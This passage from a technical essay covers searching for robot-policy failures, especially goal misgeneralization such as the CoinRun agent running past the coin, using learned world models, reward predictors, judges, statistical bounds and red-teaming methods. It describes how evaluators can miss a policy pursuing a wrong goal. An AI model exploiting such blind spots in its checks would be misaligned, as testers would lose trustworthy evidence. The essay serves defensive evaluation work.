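But a simulator's α and β are not fixed. For the noisy policies, α must have been at least 45% at the lowest noise level, 23% at the next and 12% at the highest. The margins of error are wide, but if this trend is real, the likely reason is that slight noise produces near misses, which the model can easily show as successes, while heavy noise leaves the arm far from completing the task.

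For the original policy, β was at least 24% on LIBERO-Spatial and at least 66% on LIBERO-Long, which has longer tasks. Errors build up over a long rollout, and they are more likely to turn a successful run into a failed one than the reverse.

The judge also makes errors. In Quevedo and colleagues' check on real RT-1 videos, GPT-4o recognized only 81% of successes but rarely mistook a failure for a success. This pattern would lower simulated success rates, while a lenient judge would raise them. Jeon, Ye and colleagues, in *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models*, give their vision-language judge a written rubric, partly to keep the world model's errors from affecting the score.

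The Veo study is harder to explain this way, because its simulation underrated the strongest checkpoint in altered scenes, including those where real success was low. At a real success rate of 20%, underrating requires the rate of invented successes (α) to be less than a quarter of the rate of lost ones (β). Broad training may have made Veo less likely to invent successes, and human judges may have refused to count successes that looked physically wrong. The team did not separate these possibilities, though Veo's trouble with small objects is a plausible source of lost successes.

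It matters whether a simulation underrates or overrates a policy. Underrating leads to false alarms, which take up time on a real robot, while overrating can hide the fault that the test was meant to find.

A policy with the wrong goal may be easier to simulate than a noisy one, even if both fail equally often, because its movements can still be skilful. The CoinRun agent ran and jumped skilfully past the coin. Similarly, when a robot arm reaches smoothly for a banana, the movement is probably common in its world model's training data, and there is no near miss for the model to turn into a success. This is a reason for optimism about tests like the one with the brush, but experiments with noise, early checkpoints and unfamiliar toys do not test the idea directly. A direct test would run a policy known to have learned the wrong goal in matched real and simulated scenes, and count how often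 it went for the same object in both.

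## What a search for failures can and cannot show

A tester rarely knows in advance which change will expose a policy's fault. Moving the coin is an obvious test once someone has noticed that it never moved in training, but a policy trained on real recordings could depend on anything that happened to stay constant. The tester may have to search through hundreds of configurations, roughly like this:

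1. Propose configurations, at random or by editing earlier ones.
2. Run the policy in each of them inside the world model.
3. Score every rollout.
4. Keep the worst configurations and propose new ones that resemble them.
5. Confirm the surviving failures outside the model, in the real environment or a trusted simulator.

### A search in a true simulator

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* shows how well such a search can work when the simulator is an ordinary program with no prediction errors. Its purpose is to train better policies, not to test finished ones, but it finds levels in much the same way. An adversary, which is the part of the training program that picks levels, looks for levels θ where the current policy π falls furthest short of the best achievable score, that is, where its regret is highest:

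G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

V is the average total reward, and the maximum is over all policies π′. A search for low scores alone could return many levels that no policy can solve. Those levels have zero regret, so a search for high regret excludes them.

The experiments use three grid worlds, each with a wrong goal that an agent could easily learn. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key makes sense, but a few have 10 keys and 3 chests.

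With ordinary random sampling, the policies learned the wrong goal unless about 10% of training levels distinguished it from the right one, although 1% was enough in the dish world. If scores run from 0 to 1 and a share α of levels distinguishes the goals, failing all of those levels lowers a policy's average score by at most α. Training that stops slightly short of the optimum may therefore leave the fault in place.

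The regret search usually made the rare levels much more common in training. In the corner world, every version prevented the fault when only 1% of the original levels separated the goals. The strongest version prevented the fault in all three worlds at every nonzero share of these levels tested, down to one in 100,000. This version edited promising levels to make similar ones and calculated the best possible score exactly with a graph algorithm.

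A tester with a learned model would usually have no such algorithm. When the researchers instead treated the highest score achieved so far as the best possible, the same search did worse than random sampling in the world with keys and chests. High scores there are hard to reach by chance, so a poor result could look close to the best possible.

The search is also limited to the levels it can propose. If no original level separated the goals and the edits could not create one that did, the search had nothing to find. When the edits could create such levels, the search prevented the fault even when it started with none.

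### When the reward predictor shares the policy's mistake

The grid worlds give the correct reward in every level, and the paper lists this as an assumption. A reward predictor trained on ordinary CoinRun levels might reward reaching the end wall instead. If a tester then moved the coin to the middle, the regret in points would be:

| Policy | True regret | Regret according to the reward predictor |
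|---|---|---|
| **Runs past the coin to the end** | 10 | 0 |
| **Stops at the coin** | 0 | 10 |

The search would discard the moved-coin level when testing the faulty policy and keep it as evidence against a correct policy. More rollouts would not correct these errors, because every rollout gets the same wrong score.

No published experiment appears to test this argument directly. The closest evidence comes from Langosco and colleagues' experiment, in which the critic assigned value to the wall instead of the coin.

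Li, Lee and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, studied a related error in CoinRun. They made coins "poisonous", so that collecting one sometimes subtracted 10 points, with no visible change. The unmodified game stood in for the world model and the poisonous version for reality. Their method could locate the error, but it started from a real run with the correct score. If the model and the policy share a mistake, the simulated result looks fine, so nobody has a reason to collect that real run.

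A direct experiment would require few resources. Someone could train a Dreamer model on ordinary CoinRun recordings, give it frames from levels with moved coins, and record the reward it predicts as the faulty agent reaches the empty wall.

The simplest remedy is an independent judge that watches the decoded video. *WorldFailBench* used two general-purpose models, Doubao-Seed-2-1-Pro and ChatGPT 6, which agreed on 90.1% of outcomes. An expert settled the rest, and in an audit, 97% of the agreed labels matched human judgement. Such judges did not learn the task's reward from levels with the coin at the wall. But they still depend on the frames, so if the world model moves the coin back to the wall, they will pass the faulty policy too. An error rate of 3% may also exceed the failure rate the tester is trying to measure.

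A hand-written test, such as checking whether the character touched the coin before the episode ended, avoids learned preferences. It works well if the simulation explicitly records positions. In a video model, another program first has to find the character and the coin in each frame. For a task like tidying a kitchen, the test is also hard to write.

More varied data would address the cause, because the reward predictor needs examples of the end wall without a coin. People could label still pictures of this without running any policy. But someone would first have to realize that the coin's position needs to vary, and the search was supposed to make that foresight unnecessary. An independent judge needs only a description of the intended goal, so it is the better place to start. A tester could then search for rollouts where the judge and the reward predictor disagree.

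### Why a search finds the model's errors

Even with perfect scoring, the worst rollouts are not a fair sample of the policy's failures. Let s(c) be how badly the policy really does in configuration c, and e(c) the error that the world model adds. The search sees only the sum:

ŝ(c) = s(c) + e(c)

A configuration can come out on top because the policy fails there or because the model does. As an illustration, suppose that s and e are independent and normally distributed, and that e averages zero. If a configuration scores x above the average, the part due to model error is on average

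x · σ_e² / (σ_s² + σ_e²)

where σ_s² and σ_e² are the two variances. With equal variances, half of the apparent badness is the model's error. In unfamiliar configurations σ_e² is probably larger, and those are the configurations worth searching.

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) show in *Where World Models Break* how easily a deliberate search can find such errors. They compared LeWorldModel's predictions for Push-T with the simulator over 12,016 valid starting conditions. With 64 evaluations per run, random search found a severe error in 10.9% of runs and a standard optimizer in 40.6%. Their method, which also tries replacing one variable at a time, found one in 54.7%, though its lead over the standard optimizer could be chance.

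The errors also tended to recur. Selected conditions still had high errors with new random seeds, and a separate test found high errors in neighbouring conditions too. The worst errors averaged 1.252 around the top-scoring conditions and at most 0.608 around comparison points. A failure may therefore still come from the model even if it recurs on every rerun and in similar scenes.

Some of these errors would make it look as if the policy had the wrong goal. In an example from *WorldFailBench*, a robot collecting laundry grasped at a cloth and dropped it, but in the world model the same policy reached for the basket. A tester who saw only the world model's version would conclude that the policy had chosen the wrong object, when its actual problem was a weak grip.

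### False alarms and missed failures

Suppose a tester simulates 1,000 configurations, and the policy would really fail in 2% of them. The simulation detects 80% of these failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of the configurations where the policy would succeed.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy really fails** | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| **Policy really succeeds** | 49 | 931 | 980 |
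| **Total** | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 alarms, about 25%, are real failures. Following up alarms is still useful, because it finds failures about 12 times as often as real trials in randomly chosen configurations, which would find one 2% of the time.

The advantage depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 1%, about 62% of alarms would be real. If the search drifted towards configurations that the model handles badly and the rate rose to 20%, there would be 196 false alarms and only 7.5% of alarms would be real. If the reward predictor made the same mistake as the policy, the simulation might detect none of the 20 failures while raising 49 false alarms. The tester would check all 49, find nothing wrong, and perhaps trust the policy more.

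A detection rate of 80% may also be optimistic. *WorldFailBench* tested seven world models on 60 pairs of nearly identical scenes in the robot simulator RoboTwin, chosen because a policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points between the two scenes in each pair. In 400 of the 420 comparisons, the world model understated the difference. Repeating the runs in RoboTwin reproduced the differences to within about 2 points on average, so the tendency of unusually large differences to shrink when measured again can't explain this result.

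In one pair, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted that the policy would do better after the turn, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of 20 points. A search for failures using any of these models could easily miss this one.

### What 300 clean rollouts bound

Suppose a tester draws 300 configurations at random and gets no alarms. If the chance of an alarm on each draw is q, the chance of getting none in 300 draws is (1 − q)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when q is about 1%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the alarm rate is below 1%.

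The real failure rate p is a different quantity. If the simulation detects a share d of real failures, the alarm rate is at least d × p, so p can be as high as q / d:

| Share of real failures detected | Upper bound on real failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 9.9% |
| 0% | None |

The tester has to estimate d separately, for instance by running policies with known faults. If the tester detected all of 20 known failures in simulation, d would be at least 86% with 95% confidence, assuming the unknown faults are as easy to detect as the known ones. Finding no failures at all can also be a reason to check whether the scoring is too lenient. If the tester expected the 5% false-alarm rate from the earlier example, 300 rollouts should have produced about 15 false alarms, and the chance of getting none would be about one in five million.

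The calculation assumes independent random draws. If the 300 rollouts were 30 repeats in each of 10 scenes, and the policy either always failed or always succeeded in a given scene, they would count as only 10 draws, and the bound would be 26%. The bound also applies only to the kinds of configuration sampled, so testing 300 levels with the coin at the end wall gives no information about levels where the coin is somewhere else.

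This formula doesn't apply to an adaptive search that finds no failures, because the search chooses each configuration based on earlier results. Its result may be more reassuring than one from random sampling if the same search method has already found similar planted faults, but it doesn't give a comparable percentage.

### Setting aside unreliable rollouts

One way to reduce false alarms is to stop a rollout when the video no longer matches the policy's commands. Tseng, Hussein and colleagues (2026), in *SC3-Eval*, use one network both to predict frames from actions and to work out actions from frames. After each stretch of l steps, they compare the commanded actions a with the recovered actions â:

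U = (1/l) Σ ‖a_i − â_i‖

The rollout stops if U exceeds a threshold. The test of this rule used seven versions of a table-clearing policy. Four put utensils in a bin and rubbish in a trash can, as in the world model's training data, and three did the reverse. The table gives the correlation between simulated and real success rates at different thresholds.

| Rollouts stopped | Familiar task | Reversed task |
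|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.956 | 0.853 |
| **2.2%** | 0.974 | 0.881 |
| **4.9%** | 0.984 | 0.870 |
| **10.2%** | 0.941 | 0.902 |

Stopping a few rollouts helped on both tasks. The correlations are easier to achieve than they look, because each policy contributes three points, one each for following the instruction, lifting objects and placing them. Placing was much harder than following instructions for every policy, so a simulation can get a high correlation partly by reproducing that difference in difficulty.

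Stopping 10.2% of rollouts made results worse on the familiar task. Tseng and colleagues think that most of the additional rollouts stopped would have continued correctly, so stopping them turned successes into failures. A search should count stopped rollouts as unknown. Counting them as failures would make the problem worse, because the search would keep returning to scenes where the model drifts.

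The same study compared individual simulated runs with real ones from the same starting scene. When the real policy failed to follow the instruction, which is the failure category closest to a wrong goal, the simulated run failed in the same way 61% of the time. When the real run had no failure, the simulated run also had none 53% of the time. Taken at face value, that is a false-alarm rate of 47%, far above the invented 5%. Some of the mismatch may be chance, because a policy can succeed once and fail the next time from the same start. Tseng and colleagues do not report how often two real runs agree. *SC3-Eval* still matched real outcomes more often than the three other world models in the comparison.

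The check can also miss some failures. It recovers the arm's movements, so U could stay low if a cup disappears while the arm moves exactly as commanded.

Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, estimate uncertainty for each small part of a frame, which could help with a disappearing cup. They train an extra network to give the probability q that the model's error there is below a chosen limit. In one version, the training penalty is

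(q − y)²

where y is 1 if the error is below the limit and 0 if it isn't. On average, the penalty is lowest when q equals the true probability, so the network has no incentive to overstate its confidence. In one generated video, a carrot appeared from nowhere in a robot's gripper, and the method marked that area as uncertain.

Mei and colleagues also tested the method on 50 real robot runs with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting, clutter, target objects or gripper coverings, and report that it still flagged the unreliable areas. But its mathematical guarantee holds only within the training distribution. Even on ordinary test data, the correlation between confidence and error was modest (−0.37 for one version and −0.17 for another).

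Discarding every uncertain rollout would reduce false alarms, but it would also remove many of the shifted configurations the search was meant to cover, which are good candidates for real trials.

### Predicting failures without a rollout

In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) avoid errors in simulated motion by predicting a robot policy's failures from still photographs. They edit photographs of the robot's starting scene, for example to change the lighting or add a person, and measure how far each edited photograph is from familiar ones in the policy's internal representation. They predict failure when this distance exceeds a threshold, which they set so that the share of ordinary photographs above it matches the policy's ordinary failure rate.

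The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for another, across twelve changes and more than 500 real trials. The method correctly predicted that one policy would handle a person standing near the table but not a different table height, which cut its success rate from about 65% to 10%. Majumdar and colleagues then collected about 100 demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst predictions. Training on these demonstrations raised success rates in those conditions by a factor of 2 to 7.

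This is an easy way to decide which changes to test first, but it is poorly suited to detecting goal misgeneralization because it looks for scenes that are unfamiliar to the policy. If the CoinRun policy's internal code barely represents the coin, moving the coin will barely change the code, and the method will predict success. This is an inference, since Majumdar and colleagues tested grasping policies that had not been deliberately given a wrong goal. They note that the method also cannot detect changes that a camera does not show, such as a heavier object.

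### Confirming with real trials

One confirmed failure shows that the policy can fail in that configuration, even after many false alarms. Testers can use props for dangerous scenes, as the Gemini Robotics Team did with its simulated hazards. They should also check the cause of a failure. If a robot takes a banana instead of a brush, testers can remove the banana to see whether the robot can pick up the brush at all.

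When a real run goes worse than the simulation predicted, Li, Lee and colleagues' method can find the errors responsible. It takes the recorded run, replaces parts of it with the world model's predictions, and measures how much of the lost score returns. It then repeatedly subdivides the parts that affect the score. In a game of Pong with 15 random screen blackouts, only two had caused the drop in score from 21 to 15, and one of them came more than 50 steps before the first lost point. In 1,000-step CoinRun trials, the method located the harmful coin events with 136 rollouts. These tests all used modified simulators with a few planted errors, whereas a learned model may make small errors at every step.

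Confirming alarms does not give the policy's overall failure rate, because the alarms are a biased selection. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, estimate the average score by combining many simulated trials with a few real ones. They run n randomly chosen configurations in both the simulator and reality, and N more in simulation only. In the simpler version of their method, the estimate is

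μ̂ = (1/N) Σ f_j + (1/n) Σ (Y_i − f_i)

where f is a simulated score and Y a real one. The second term corrects the simulator's average error. For example, if a policy succeeds in 70% of the extra simulated trials, and in the paired trials it succeeds 68% of the time in simulation and 60% in reality, the estimate is 70 − 8 = 62%.

With 60 paired trials, the method reduced the number of real trials needed for the same precision by over 25% for one policy and over 20% for another, where the correlations between real and simulated scores were 0.72 and 0.59. It gave no reduction when the correlation was about −0.05. The method helps only if the difference between real and simulated scores varies less than the real scores do. When real and simulated scores vary equally, this requires a correlation above 0.5. Adding simulated trials cannot make up for a weak correlation. Even with up to 50,000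 more, the uncertainty in the 60 pairs limited the precision. Badithela and colleagues used a conventional physics simulator and left learned video models to future work.

The paired configurations have to be a random sample, so a tester can't reuse the alarms for this purpose. But random sampling is a poor way to find rare failures. If a policy fails in 2% of configurations, 60 random trials will contain no failure about 30% of the time. A tester who wants to find both the overall failure rate and the rare failures needs two separate sets of real trials.
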